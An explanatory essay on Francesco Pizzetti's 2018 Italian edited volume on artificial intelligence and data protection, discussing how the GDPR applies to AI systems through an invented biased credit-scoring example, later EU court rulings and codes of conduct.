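# Francesco Pizzetti's edited volume "Intelligenza artificiale, protezione dei dati personali e regolazione" (2018)

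## The book, its editor and its account of artificial intelligence

*Intelligenza artificiale, protezione dei dati personali e regolazione* ("Artificial intelligence, personal data protection and regulation") is a collection of essays in Italian, edited by the constitutional lawyer Francesco (Franco) Pizzetti and published in Turin by Giappichelli in 2018. Its contributors ask how the law on personal data governs AI systems and what further rules such systems need. They focus mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of information about people, which began to apply on 25 May 2018.

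Not all the contributors approach the subject as data protection specialists. *L'Intelligenza Artificiale nel dettato costituzionale* (Colapietro and Moretti, 2020), an article on AI and the Italian constitution, cites four of the chapters. A. Caselli writes about the move from the "artifices of intelligence" to artificial intelligence (from page 193), and G. F. Italiano about AI's past, present and future (from page 209). Roberta Angelini's chapter on governance and A. Spina's on digital medicine come about a hundred pages later. Giuseppe D'Acquisto and Raffaele Bifulco also contribute.

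The plan for the volume changed before publication. Angelini (2017) published her chapter, *Intelligenza artificiale e governance*, a year early in the review *Astrid Rassegna*, with a note announcing the book as "IA e GDPR" and a subtitle that included the internet of things. By 2018 the title no longer mentioned the internet of things and included the word "regulation". Angelini was an official of Italy's competition authority, on secondment to the Prime Minister's office.

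The book is different from a later Giappichelli volume by Pizzetti and others. D'Acquisto and Bifulco contributed to both, but the later volume is mainly about the GDPR and Italy's amended privacy code.

### Pizzetti and the law of 2018

Pizzetti was professor of constitutional law at the University of Turin and a former president of the Garante, Italy's independent data protection authority. In 2015 he edited a study for Astrid on search engines and the protection of the person. He explained what he thought the GDPR was for in a piece separate from the AI volume, *La protezione dei dati personali dalla direttiva al nuovo regolamento* (Pizzetti, 2018), which first appeared in 2016 as the preface to a book marking the Garante's twentieth anniversary.

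Three terms of data protection law recur throughout the book.

*Personal data* means any information, trivial or intimate, about an identified or identifiable living person. A name qualifies, and so does a browsing history without a name if someone could reasonably trace it to an individual.

The *controller* is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. If a hospital buys diagnostic software and uses it to analyse patients' scans for their treatment, the hospital is normally the controller, even though another company wrote the software. A company that handles data only on the controller's behalf is a *processor* and has duties of its own.

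A *supervisory authority* is the independent public body that oversees the application of these rules in a member state. In Italy, it is the Garante.

Before the GDPR, European data protection rested on a 1995 directive. A directive sets an aim that each member state must meet through its own laws, while a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly in every member state. Pizzetti put more weight on the change in who must assess risk, and when, than on the change of legal instrument. Under the GDPR, controllers must judge for themselves, before they start processing data, how much the processing endangers people's rights, and choose their safeguards accordingly. Where they use new technologies that put those rights at high risk, they must carry out an impact assessment, a prior study of the danger, and in some cases consult the data protection authority.

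Pizzetti also thought it was no longer enough for the authorities to wait for complaints and then protect the complainant. In his view, they now had to follow technology as it developed, explain its risks to the public, and protect society as a whole as well as the individual. He thought it would be a serious mistake to read the new duties as static, as people had long read the directive. He was not writing specifically about AI, but his view makes it easy to see why he would commission a book on it two years later.

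The GDPR also left much to national parliaments, and Pizzetti expected Italian law to remain central for a long time in fields such as health, employment, the press and justice. Italy kept its 2003 privacy code but amended it through Legislative Decree 101/2018, which replaced its entire first part. In his later volume, Pizzetti called the amended code an opportunity only half taken.

AI policy was at a much earlier stage. According to Contissa's *Il regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale*, the EU institutions first raised the need to update European law for AI in documents from 2017. In February of that year, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. On 25 April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, the European Commission presented a "European strategy" for AI in a communication, which is not legally binding. The EU did not adopt its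 regulation on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, until 2024. Anyone in Italy who wanted binding law for an AI system in 2018 therefore had to look to legislation written for other purposes. The GDPR was the obvious candidate, although, as Angelini pointed out, it does not expressly mention AI.

### Creatures and machines

The book has a philosophical side. *Intelligenza artificiale e dati personali* (Friso, 2022), a Padua engineering thesis, takes its epigraph from the volume. In that passage, AI is perhaps humanity's fundamental dream, to pass from created being to creator, and this very hope reveals how unresolved human nature is. Friso credits the words to Pizzetti but gives no page, so a contributor may have written them instead.

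Caselli takes up the same theme in his chapter by contrasting two artificial creatures. The Golem does exactly what its maker instructs it to do, while Frankenstein's creature goes beyond the tasks its maker sets and develops a will of its own. Colapietro and Moretti connect the two creatures with a division between AI systems that apply the procedure in their code in the same way every time and those that can also learn and change their strategy as they take in new information.

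The image was already in use, including in law. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics mentions both creatures. *Il Golem, «tipo» ebraico dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) describes the Golem as a clay android that, according to tradition, Rabbi Yehudah Loew of sixteenth-century Prague created. It traces the Golem's link with computing to the 1950s and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

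The legend fits Caselli's contrast only up to a point. In the version Longo retells, a rabbi brings the Golem to life by writing the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. The Golem is strong and obedient and, having no soul, can neither think nor feel, yet it escapes his control. A program that cannot learn can also do a great deal of harm, by carrying out a badly written instruction to the letter thousands of times a day. A lawyer would therefore be wrong to conclude from Caselli's contrast that rule-following systems are the safe ones.

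### Two winters and a recovery

Italiano's chapter presents the history of AI as a series of booms and slumps, and Colapietro and Moretti take their chronology of the slumps from it. AI researchers call these slumps "winters", periods when funding and interest declined. Italiano dates the first winter to 1974–1980 and attributes it mainly to two official reports. In the United States, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published its report on machine translation in 1966. Britain's Lighthill report followed in 1973. According to both reports, further progress was unlikely in the short term, and funders made deep cuts. A second winter lasted from 1987 to 1993.

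The founding dates are the conventional ones. Angelini names Alan Turing's 1950 essay on computing machinery and intelligence, and the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to which people trace John McCarthy's phrase "artificial intelligence". Machine learning, which means building a system by fitting it to example data instead of writing out its rules, is nearly as old. She credits the idea to Arthur Samuel in 1959. (Her text says he applied it to chess; the paper she cites is about checkers.)

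The main change by 2018 was in the supply of data and computing power. Colapietro and Moretti attribute the renewed interest in AI to better data processing, and to machine learning in particular. They also cite an estimate by the Garante and two other Italian authorities that the world created 28 zettabytes (28 trillion gigabytes) of data in 2018, more than ten times the figure for 2011. Angelini repeats a comparison from a British government report in which AI is the engine of the digital revolution and data are the fuel.

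This partly explains why a book on the regulation of AI should begin with data protection. The AI of the recovery needed large numbers of examples, and many of the most useful were records of people's purchases, searches, photographs and illnesses. If written rules had remained the dominant method, personal data law would still have mattered whenever a system handled someone's file, but it would have had much less bearing on how the system was built.

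### Why learning matters to a lawyer

Suppose a bank wants software to decide on loans. In the older method, called symbolic AI, programmers write the conditions: refuse if the applicant's income is below a certain sum or there is an unpaid debt, otherwise accept. With machine learning, the bank collects the records of past borrowers, marks which of them repaid, and has an algorithm search for the combination of features that best predicts repayment. The resulting rule is a large set of numerical weights that nobody writes by hand.

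How well a bank can explain a refusal to an applicant depends on the type of system it uses. With a symbolic system, someone can point to the rule that produced the refusal. Colapietro and Moretti note that symbolic systems work best in constrained settings and that people can reconstruct their operation fairly easily. Learning systems cope better with unstructured settings, but the path from data to result is harder to retrace. It is harder still with deep learning, in which many layers of calculation feed into one another. Angelini writes that humans may find it hard to steer, or even understand, how such a system learns.

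Discrimination can also come from the data. If the first bank discriminates against women, the fault is probably visible in the conditions its programmers wrote or the criteria they chose. At the second bank, the fault may lie in the loan records, either because earlier staff turned women down or because the records include few women. Angelini therefore tells institutions to check both the information a system searches and the question they put to it. She also observes that AI systems can correlate data and use them for purposes other than the ones they were collected for, which is awkward for data protection law because it ties the use of data to a stated purpose.

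Some learning systems keep adjusting after their release, and their earlier outputs help shape later ones. Pizzetti described the controller as having a duty to assess the risk before processing starts. For a system with fixed rules, that assessment can remain valid as long as the rules and their use stay the same, but it may no longer quite fit a system that has kept changing.

The distinction between systems that use symbolic rules and systems that learn a numerical model is more useful for working out what a controller can explain, test and promise than for deciding which systems the law should cover. Angelini records that the European Parliament made learning from experience an optional criterion when it listed the features that a common definition of AI should consider. The definition that the Commission's expert group published in 2019 covers both kinds of system. Researchers also build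 hybrids, so the boundary between the two is not clear.

### The objection to Frankenstein

Colapietro and Moretti grant that Caselli's comparison has some value as an illustration, but they urge care because it can feed a misleading story about AI and revive scenarios with little connection to reality. They raise this objection in a footnote, but it follows from the main argument of their article, in which they warn against describing machines as though they were people. They cite David Watson's work on the supposed similarity between artificial neural networks and brains. Watson notes that changing a single pixel can make a network misclassify a photograph, and that a network needs a great many examples to learn a distinction that a person would grasp at once.

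They measure Caselli against the expert group's definition of April 2019, which did not yet exist when he wrote. They treat it as a model of sober language and praise it for avoiding human terms such as "thinking" and "learning", but in the Italian text they quote, AI systems perceive their environment, reason on knowledge, decide on the best actions and may "learn" a numerical model. If a committee trying to write neutrally used such terms, it seems harsh to single out an essayist for a literary comparison. They were also confident that general AI, a system able to do any task a human can, was a distant hypothesis, and that view has held up less well than their point about vocabulary.

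On that point, though, they are right, partly for legal reasons. The loan model in the example above has no wish to refuse anyone. The bank chose the goal, the records and when to release the model, which is independent only in the sense that nobody wrote its weights by hand. "A will of its own" suggests a creature whose acts are no longer quite its maker's. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein abandons what he has made. Data protection law does not let a controller escape responsibility that way, because the controller answers for the processing even if nobody there can explain how the system reached its result.

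## How the GDPR applies to AI systems

Pizzetti opens the volume with a long essay of his own, *La protezione dei dati personali e la sfida dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("Personal data protection and the challenge of artificial intelligence"), which is still running at page 142. Its central argument has four steps:

1. AI systems, above all those that learn, run on data.
2. Much of that data is about identifiable people.
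3. The GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, whatever the technology.
4. The GDPR therefore already governs AI systems wherever they process such data.

This account is a reconstruction. Colapietro and Moretti, who cite the essay by page, use it only for a point about codes of conduct and certification. The book's blurb, which the bookseller Libreria Coletti reproduces, outlines the larger argument. The blurb adds that the GDPR is flexible enough to protect people's data in the world of AI too, and so can strengthen their trust.

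The GDPR's definitions make it apply to AI almost automatically. The Garante relied on it in March 2023, when it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT, and a later Giappichelli book, *Etica digitale e Intelligenza Artificiale. I rischi per la protezione dei dati*, calls the authority a true regulator in this field. Whether the GDPR applies well to AI is much harder to settle. The contributors to Pizzetti's volume had to argue the point without any decisions to go on, because the book came out before the regulation began to apply. Giorio (2018), in *Privacy e intelligenza artificiale, testo a cura del prof. Pizzetti*, announced it on a mailing list on 9 March 2018, eleven weeks before that date.

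The blurb describes the GDPR as a move from a static idea of data as a person's property to a dynamic one in which data drive a new industrial revolution. Friso cites the volume for a similar point, reasoning that several controllers in a digital economy handle the same data one after another, so responsibility has to follow the data from one controller to the next. An owner's right to sell or withhold data would do little for a person whose records have already passed from a shop to a data broker and then to a lender.

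### A defence of liberty

In a separate 2018 article in *Rivista di diritto dei media*, Pizzetti explained why these rules matter so much. He argues that digital and physical life are now so interwoven that people's freedoms are at risk without proper rules on data processing and constant supervision of it. He names AI, big data and the internet of things as part of this present-day situation. The article's subtitle calls data protection a defence of the "liberty of the moderns", a phrase that recalls Benjamin Constant's name for the private independence of the modern citizen.

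His best evidence that the GDPR protects society as well as the individual is how the regulation treats data breaches. A controller must report a breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, but must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. He says the legislator would have done the reverse if the individual's right had been the main concern. A more ordinary explanation is that people would soon stop reading the notices if every small breach produced one.

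Colapietro and Moretti develop the same idea, calling data protection a precondition for exercising other rights, though equal to them in rank. Their plainest example is a hospital's back-up system. Data security law requires the hospital to be able to recover its records, and a doctor who can still read a patient's file may save the patient's life. This broad reading matters for AI because a model may treat people unfairly without revealing anything confidential about them. If data protection covered only confidentiality, it would offer little protection against such a model.

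### A bank with a bad ledger

In an invented example, a bank trains a scoring model on 10,000 closed loans, 1,000 from the harbour district and 9,000 from the rest of the city. In both areas, 90% of borrowers repaid. But the harbour branch kept poor records, and 180 of its 900 repaid loans appear in the file as unpaid. The file therefore shows only 720 repayments out of 1,000 for the harbour district.

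The model therefore gives an average applicant a 90% chance of repaying, but only 72% if the applicant has a harbour address. The bank lends only to applicants with a chance of 80% or more. The following year, 500 otherwise average applicants from the harbour ask for a loan, and the bank refuses them all, although 450 of them would have repaid.

### What Article 5 requires of the training data

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles that bind every controller. The complaints below about purpose, minimisation and storage come from the wider debate, mostly from Colapietro and Moretti, while the argument about accuracy comes from the book.

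*Purpose limitation* bars uses of personal data that are incompatible with the stated purpose for which they were collected. The bank collected its repayment records to manage loans. To train a model on them, it must show that the new use is compatible with the old one, or rely on consent or a specific law. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible uses, as Friso notes. That would hardly help the bank, because according to the regulation's preamble, statistical results are not to be used for decisions about particular people, and such decisions are a credit score's only function.

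*Minimisation* limits the data to what the purpose requires. Machine learning encourages developers to collect more, because they often cannot tell which details will improve a prediction until they have tried them. Colapietro and Moretti describe a general habit of collecting data in bulk without checking whether the data are relevant. Under the Council of Europe's 2019 guidelines on AI, quoted in Contaldi's *Intelligenza artificiale e dati personali* (2021), developers should examine the quality, nature, origin and amount of the personal data they use, and cut redundant or marginal data during training.

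If the bank had followed that advice and left out the district, the model would have used a single repayment rate of 88.2% for the whole city, and the 500 applicants would have received their loans. Leaving out the district would not always be enough, because a branch code or a telephone prefix can stand in for an address. An auditor also needs to know who lives in the harbour to check whether the bank treats harbour residents fairly, so the bank may need to keep data that seem unnecessary for the prediction.

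*Storage limitation* requires the controller to keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. Colapietro and Moretti say that developers keep data after its original use has ended to train further systems, which makes the limits on purpose and storage practically meaningless. They give no figures for how common this is. They also do not discuss a problem that deletion itself can cause. If the bank deletes the old loan files on time, the 72% remains in the model, but the evidence that it is wrong is lost.

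The principle of *accuracy* seems to suit AI best. Controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and Colapietro and Moretti would apply this both when a developer selects the training data and throughout the system's use. They draw on Giuseppe D'Acquisto's chapter on data quality and AI in Pizzetti's volume. D'Acquisto argues that poor data quality in training can turn an occasional error into a systematic one, and so into a permanent bias that is not easy to remove (p. 266).

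Only 1.8% of the entries in the bank's file are wrong. A clerk who judged each applicant by that person's own file would be unfair to at most the 180 people with a wrong entry, and only if they applied for another loan. The model extends the error to everyone with a harbour address, including people who have never borrowed and whose own records are perfect.

The bias can also last, because the people whom the bank refuses never get the chance to repay, and so the bank gets no new records that contradict the old ones. Colapietro and Moretti describe this kind of loop, in which a system's own results appear to confirm that it works. More data would not help if the branch went on keeping its records in the same way.

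D'Acquisto rightly says "can", because an error becomes systematic only when it follows a pattern that the model can pick up. If the same 180 errors had fallen at random across all 9,000 repaid loans, the recorded rate would be about 88.2% in every district, and the bank would refuse none of the 500. A controller who reports that 98.2% of the data are correct therefore says very little about whether the model is fair.

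The GDPR's individual remedies also begin to fail here. Any of the 180 misrecorded borrowers can demand a correction under Article 16, but correcting one entry does not retrain the model. The 500 applicants have nothing to correct because all the data the bank holds about them is accurate.

### Explaining the decision and contesting it

The principles in Article 5 mainly concern a system's inputs, while other provisions protect people against its outputs. Palmerini also draws this distinction in *Algoritmi e decisioni automatizzate. Tutele esistenti e linee evolutive della regolazione*.

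Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to an *automated decision*, meaning one that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the refusal of a loan as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

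Colapietro and Moretti read the article as a general ban, which protects people even if they never object, and say it still covers decisions that a human signs only as a formality. They worry more about a person who is supposed to decide but in practice defers to the machine, a tendency that the constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini calls the algorithm's "practical force". A loan officer with forty files to clear before lunch and a score of 72% on the screen is unlikely to check the harbour branch's bookkeeping.

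They are equally doubtful about consent, an exception that the 1995 directive did not contain. Notices about AI tend to be either too general to inform anyone or too technical for most people to follow. An applicant who needs a loan also has little freedom to refuse.

The EU Court of Justice has since dealt with part of the problem in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). A woman was refused a loan after a German credit agency gave the lender a poor score for her. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the lender would usually be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in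 principle, as Colapietro and Moretti had. How much weight counts as "drawing strongly" remains a question of fact for national courts.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 also require a controller that makes automated decisions to tell people so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. This is hard to do when learning systems are opaque, and companies often claim that the code is a trade secret. One point Friso takes from the book is that opacity also makes it harder to decide who is responsible when a system discriminates or violates someone's privacy.

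For years lawyers disagreed about whether these provisions together gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. In 2020 Colapietro and Moretti thought such a right was hard to find. Only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision, and recitals are not legally binding. The legislator had copied the other safeguards in that recital into Article 22 but left this one out. Colapietro and Moretti expected the answer to depend on the courts.

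In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice found a right to an explanation in Article 15. The controller must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the outcome may be. A controller that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

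The doubts of 2020 are therefore out of date on the main point, although this right covers only automated decisions. In the example, a refused applicant could learn that an address elsewhere in the city would have raised the score from 72% to 90%, which would give the applicant good grounds for a challenge. The explanation would describe the faulty model accurately but would not reveal the 180 bad entries, so someone would still have to check the ledger.

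### Looking for the fault in advance

Article 25 gives the bank two further duties, which apply before it refuses anyone. The first is *data protection by design*, which requires the controller to build safeguards into the processing when it chooses its methods and to maintain them afterwards. The second is *data protection by default*, which requires that a system, by default, process only the data each purpose needs. Friso, citing the book, explains that protection by design applies throughout the processing and changes with the risks, while protection by default works through an automatic setting. He considers protection by default well suited to AI, where so much happens without human intervention.

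A sensible design step for the bank would be to ask why the harbour's repayment rate is so low before training a model on the data. The file lists 280 harbour loans as unpaid, but 180 of them were repaid. An employee who compared 50 of the 280 with the borrowers' bank statements would find about 32 mistakes. The check might take a day or two.

It is difficult to know which check to make, because a learned model can pick up patterns its designers never thought of. Colapietro and Moretti concede that the duty is not easy to comply with. The duty also binds controllers but not the companies that write their software, which the preamble only encourages to keep data protection in mind. A small bank that buys a finished model may have no access to the training data.

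Article 35 requires the bank to carry out an impact assessment, since the regulation expressly includes systematic, extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them. The bank must describe the processing, justify its necessity, assess the risks to people's rights and set out its countermeasures. Colapietro and Moretti cite guidance from the EU's data protection authorities under which these rights include freedom from discrimination as well as privacy. They would also extend the assessment to ethical and social effects on the community.

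Their reservation is that the controller carries out the assessment, and needs to understand both data protection law and how the system works. A bank that considers only passwords and encryption will correctly report that the file is secure, but will miss other risks to the applicants. Pizzetti welcomed the controller's new responsibility for judging risk, but acknowledged in his 2018 article that it moves the individual into the background, though the GDPR formally keeps the individual at the centre. It also makes the 500 applicants depend on the diligence of the bank that is about to refuse them, at least until an authority investigates. He put much of his hope in instruments that would help controllers assess risk properly. The title of his chapter in *Regolare la tecnologia* (2018) calls codes of conduct and certification "essential" for applying the GDPR to AI.

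### When the data are not personal

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which no one can link to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Colapietro and Moretti accept that some AI involves no personal data, but they find the line between personal and anonymous data increasingly hard to draw, because analysts can combine data sets and infer facts about individuals from material that looked anonymous. Removing the names from the bank's 10,000 files would not make them anonymous if a loan's date, amount and district still identified one borrower.

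Many datasets contain both personal and non-personal data. A bank's cash machine records, for instance, may combine technical readings with customers' withdrawals. Under the European Commission's 2019 guidance, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset if the two kinds of data are inextricably linked, even if the personal part is small.

Inferred data matter more, because the GDPR can apply to them even when the training data are anonymous. Suppose the bank trained its model only on district totals, such as 720 repayments out of 1,000. Those totals are anonymous, but once the bank attaches the resulting 72% to a named applicant, it has created new information about that person, and the GDPR applies to it. The Court had already interpreted personal data broadly in *Nowak* (December 2017), holding that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data. Pizzetti's second premise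 is therefore strongest when someone uses a system to judge people, whatever data it was trained on.

However, if the definition of personal data is so wide that nearly all data relate to somebody, data protection law has to regulate nearly everything with the same few authorities. Colapietro and Moretti cite N. Purtova's 2018 article *The law of everything*, whose title describes this danger.

A trained model consists of numbers rather than records about people, which raises the question of whether it is anonymous if it was trained on personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that such a model is not always anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the training subjects' data from it, or obtain them through queries, even by accident, is insignificant.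 Authorities must decide this case by case, based on the developer's documentation.

The Board also considered models trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, the breach can make its later use unlawful too, and another company that deploys it should first make appropriate inquiries about its origin. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, but it does apply to any personal data that users enter. The opinion expressly excludes automated decisions, compatibility of purposes, data protection by design and impact assessments, so it resolves few of the bank's problems.

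More recent developments favour a narrower definition of personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal for everyone in every case, so a recipient with no realistic means of identifying the people behind them may fall outside the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR, under which whether data are personal depends on who holds them. It also proposed stating that developing and operating AI can count as a legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds for processing, and relaxing Article 22 so that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. In February 2026 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged the legislators not to adopt the new definition. A narrower definition would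 weaken Pizzetti's argument, which rests on the premise that much of the data AI uses is personal.

In a footnote to his 2018 article, Pizzetti urged authorities and scholars to apply the experience of data protection to every kind of data, including anonymous data analysed by AI. He argued that protecting data had become vital to social, economic and political life as a whole. The bank example illustrates his point. If the bank closed its harbour branch because of those 720 repayments out of 1,000, a false figure would harm a whole district, and the GDPR would give the residents no right to have the decision explained.

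## What regulation the book asks for

The word *regolazione* in the book's title covers more than legislation. Mobilio's *L'intelligenza artificiale e i rischi di una "disruption" della regolamentazione giuridica* (2020) treats law as one part of a wider category that includes any deliberate attempt to influence behaviour, including technical standards and the way engineers write software. Several kinds of regulation could apply to the bank with the bad ledger. Parliament could pass a statute forbidding lenders to score people by address, which would bind every lender until Parliament changed it. The Garante, as supervisory authority, could inspect this one bank's model and order the bank to stop using it. Or the lenders' association could write a code of conduct under which members check their records before training a model on them. Codes, guidelines and certificates of this sort are *soft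 law*, meaning they guide behaviour without being statutes.

Under Italy's amended privacy code, the Garante can adopt "deontological rules" for fields that the GDPR leaves to national law, and anyone who ignores those rules processes data unlawfully. Dianora Poletti, introducing the conference volume *Regolare la tecnologia*, therefore thinks "soft law" now only loosely describes what the authorities issue.

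### Pizzetti's case for codes of conduct

Pizzetti set out his case for soft law in a companion text to the AI book, the chapter "GDPR e Intelligenza artificiale" in *Regolare la tecnologia*. The chapter grew out of two talks he gave in Pisa in June and October 2018. Its opening note refers readers to his Giappichelli essay for a fuller treatment of the same theme. Colapietro and Moretti cite that essay on codes and certification, so the two texts overlap at least on those subjects. The argument about chains of processing comes from the companion chapter.

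Pizzetti thinks the GDPR was in a way outdated from the start. Preparatory work began in 2009 and the Commission published its proposal in January 2012, before cheap processing power and very large databases were common. The regulation's duties for controllers are designed for a case in which one controller plans one operation, assesses the risks and picks the safeguards. But AI tends to involve what Pizzetti calls a "chain of processing", in which data and products pass between many parties.

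A scanner that helps diagnose tumours, for example, may involve four organisations. One company collects patients' scans, a second uses them to train a model, a third builds the model into a machine, and a hospital uses the machine on a patient. If each handles personal data for its own purposes, each is a separate controller. Pizzetti finds the GDPR's rule for joint controllers of little use here, because it applies only to those who decide the purposes and means together.

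Pizzetti considers the GDPR's rights more modern than its duties, because many of the rights make sense only if controllers deal with one another. If a patient's file wrongly lists diabetes and she has it corrected, the hospital must pass the correction on to everyone who received the file, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Those recipients need to be able to find her record, but none of the duties the GDPR gives controllers requires them to agree on a common format or decide who answers her request.

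Pizzetti wants codes of conduct to close that gap, and calls them the "main road" for doing so. An approved code would work as a sort of annex to the GDPR for one field of activity. It could settle how companies label records, how quickly they must pass on corrections and which company the patient should write to. He regards the GDPR as a method as much as a set of rules, so he is comfortable leaving such details to instruments that are easier to revise than a regulation. He also wants authorities to check that controllers have made it practical for people to use their rights.

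Pizzetti does not really deal with the fact that the associations that write codes usually represent one trade. The scan collector, the developer, the manufacturer and the hospital would probably belong to four different associations. A code for hospitals cannot bind a developer that never signs it, and Pizzetti sees the problem precisely in the handover between them.

### How codes and certificates work

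Under Article 40 of the GDPR, a body representing controllers or processors drafts a code that spells out how its members will apply the regulation. The code can cover security, notices to the public and data protection by design, among many other subjects. The body submits the draft to the national authority, which approves it if the safeguards are sufficient. Where the processing spans several member states, the European Data Protection Board first gives an opinion, and the Commission can then make the code valid throughout the Union. Under Article 41, an independent body accredited by the authority monitors private members, handles complaints and can suspend or exclude a member.

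Under Article 42, an individual controller or processor seeks certification by asking a certification body to check particular processing operations against criteria that the authority or the Board has approved. A certificate lasts up to three years and can be renewed. Seals and marks show the public that an organisation holds one. Under Article 43, certification bodies themselves need accreditation.

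Following a code of conduct or holding a certificate counts as evidence of compliance, and an authority takes it into account when setting a fine, but the controller remains fully responsible and can still face enforcement. Certification applies to processing operations, so a software company cannot have its model certified as a product and let every bank that buys it rely on the seal.

Pizzetti compares the European codes with two Italian instruments, the deontological rules and the "guarantee measures" for especially sensitive data.

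| Instrument | Who starts it | What it covers | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | An association of controllers or processors | Almost any part of the GDPR | The monitoring body can suspend or exclude the member |
| Certification | One controller or processor | Particular processing operations | The certifier can withdraw the certificate |
| Deontological rules | The Garante | Fields left to national law | The processing is unlawful |
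| Guarantee measures | The Garante | Health, genetic and biometric data | The processing lacks a condition it needs to be lawful |

The Garante must hold a public consultation of at least sixty days on both Italian instruments. Under the GDPR's preamble, associations drawing up codes of conduct should consult the people affected where feasible, but Article 40 doesn't require public consultation. This is a weakness in the instrument Pizzetti prefers, because the lenders' association could write its code without hearing from anyone in the harbour district.

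Regulators have approved some codes of conduct since. The 2018 decree repealed Italy's old code on consumer credit databases and gave the industry six months to propose a new one under Article 40, and the Garante approved it in September 2019. Belgium's authority approved a code for cloud providers in 2021. These codes are useful within their sectors, but neither links everyone in the chain from data collector to final user.

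### Can the rules grow by themselves?

Raffaele Bifulco's chapter concerns AI, the internet and "spontaneous order". Friedrich Hayek popularized this term for order that arises from many people's actions without anybody designing it, as in a language. Applied to AI, the idea raises the question of whether rules can develop through practice or a public authority has to impose them.

A separate article from the same spring gives a good idea of how Italian constitutional lawyers were discussing this. Venanzoni (2018), in *Intersezioni costituzionali*, sees the internet and AI as a spontaneous legal order with no centre, made up of court judgments, fragments of legislation, soft law and private standards. One of his examples is the World Wide Web Consortium, a non-governmental body of companies, universities and others. Its recommendations on how the web should work carry weight because of its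 reputation.

The best argument for letting rules grow out of practice is that engineers and companies are the first to learn what goes wrong and what a fix costs, and they can change a standard in months. Mobilio reports that supporters of self-regulation make the same claims and add that it is cheaper and more responsive to the market. The GDPR supports their point about speed, since it began to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed it.

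The best case for imposed rules begins with the companies that would otherwise shape the practice. Mobilio points out that the big technology companies prefer ethical principles to binding law partly because breaking the principles has no tangible consequences. The companies also write these principles without representing anyone else, and without the openness expected of a parliament. Venanzoni himself worries that private networks threaten personal freedom, identity and data, and sees protecting fundamental rights against them as the new constitutional question. The early optimism had faded by 2023, when Michela Manetti, in a volume edited by Ladu and Maccabiani (2023), described the triumph and then the undeniable decline of the idea of an absolutely free internet.

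Venanzoni's most striking but weakest evidence is a pair of decisions on net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic equally. In November 2017 India's telecoms regulator defended the principle, and a few weeks later its American counterpart abandoned it. He suggests that the two decisions, though uncoordinated, balance each other globally. But the Indian rule doesn't help an American customer whose provider slows down a website.

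A lot depends on whether the people harmed by a bad rule can challenge it. Web standards do fairly well on this test, because a standard that breaks websites annoys the developers who would have to adopt it. Credit scoring does badly, because the harbour applicants cannot see the model and the bank never discovers its mistake.

Codes of conduct under the GDPR fall between the two positions, since companies draft them and a public authority approves them. Mobilio wants law and self-regulation to complement each other. That seems right, provided the authority has enough staff and technical knowledge to reject a bad code.

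### Medicine as the hard case

A. Spina's chapter, around page 320, is about algorithms in medicine, a field that is particularly difficult for Pizzetti's approach. The GDPR allows member states to add conditions for health, genetic and biometric data, and Italy does so through its guarantee measures. In the companion chapter, Pizzetti asks whether such national measures rule out European codes in the same field or only limit them, which the Italian legislator did not specify.

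Pizzetti leaves open whether a code valid throughout the Union would prevail over a national guarantee measure, and asks for a shared European answer. For example, a code might let hospitals share pseudonymised scans with developers under certain safeguards, while an Italian measure also required a second hospital doctor to approve each transfer. A hospital in Turin could skip the approval if the code prevailed, but if national measures prevailed, a developer working with hospitals in ten countries might face ten sets of extra conditions. The more natural reading is that the hospital must satisfy both, since the GDPR expressly allows the national conditions and a code only specifies how to apply the GDPR.

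The other problem is that a developer may retrain a diagnostic model several times between the Garante's reviews of its guarantee measures, which must take place at least every two years. Pizzetti ends the chapter by warning that AI in health and scientific research may develop much faster than authorities and legislators can regulate it.

Some questions in medicine also need a statute, even if soft law can be adopted quickly. In 2020 Italy's health ministry wanted to profile every patient in the national health service by chronic illness and income, to divide the health budget among the regions. Cerrina Feroni recounts in *Il Garante per la protezione dei dati personali come Garante dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* that the Garante objected because the plan had no basis in legislation, and that the Council of State, which advises the government, agreed. A code of conduct could not have supplied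 that basis, and Parliament ought to decide whether the state may sort the whole population by illness.

### What the legislators chose

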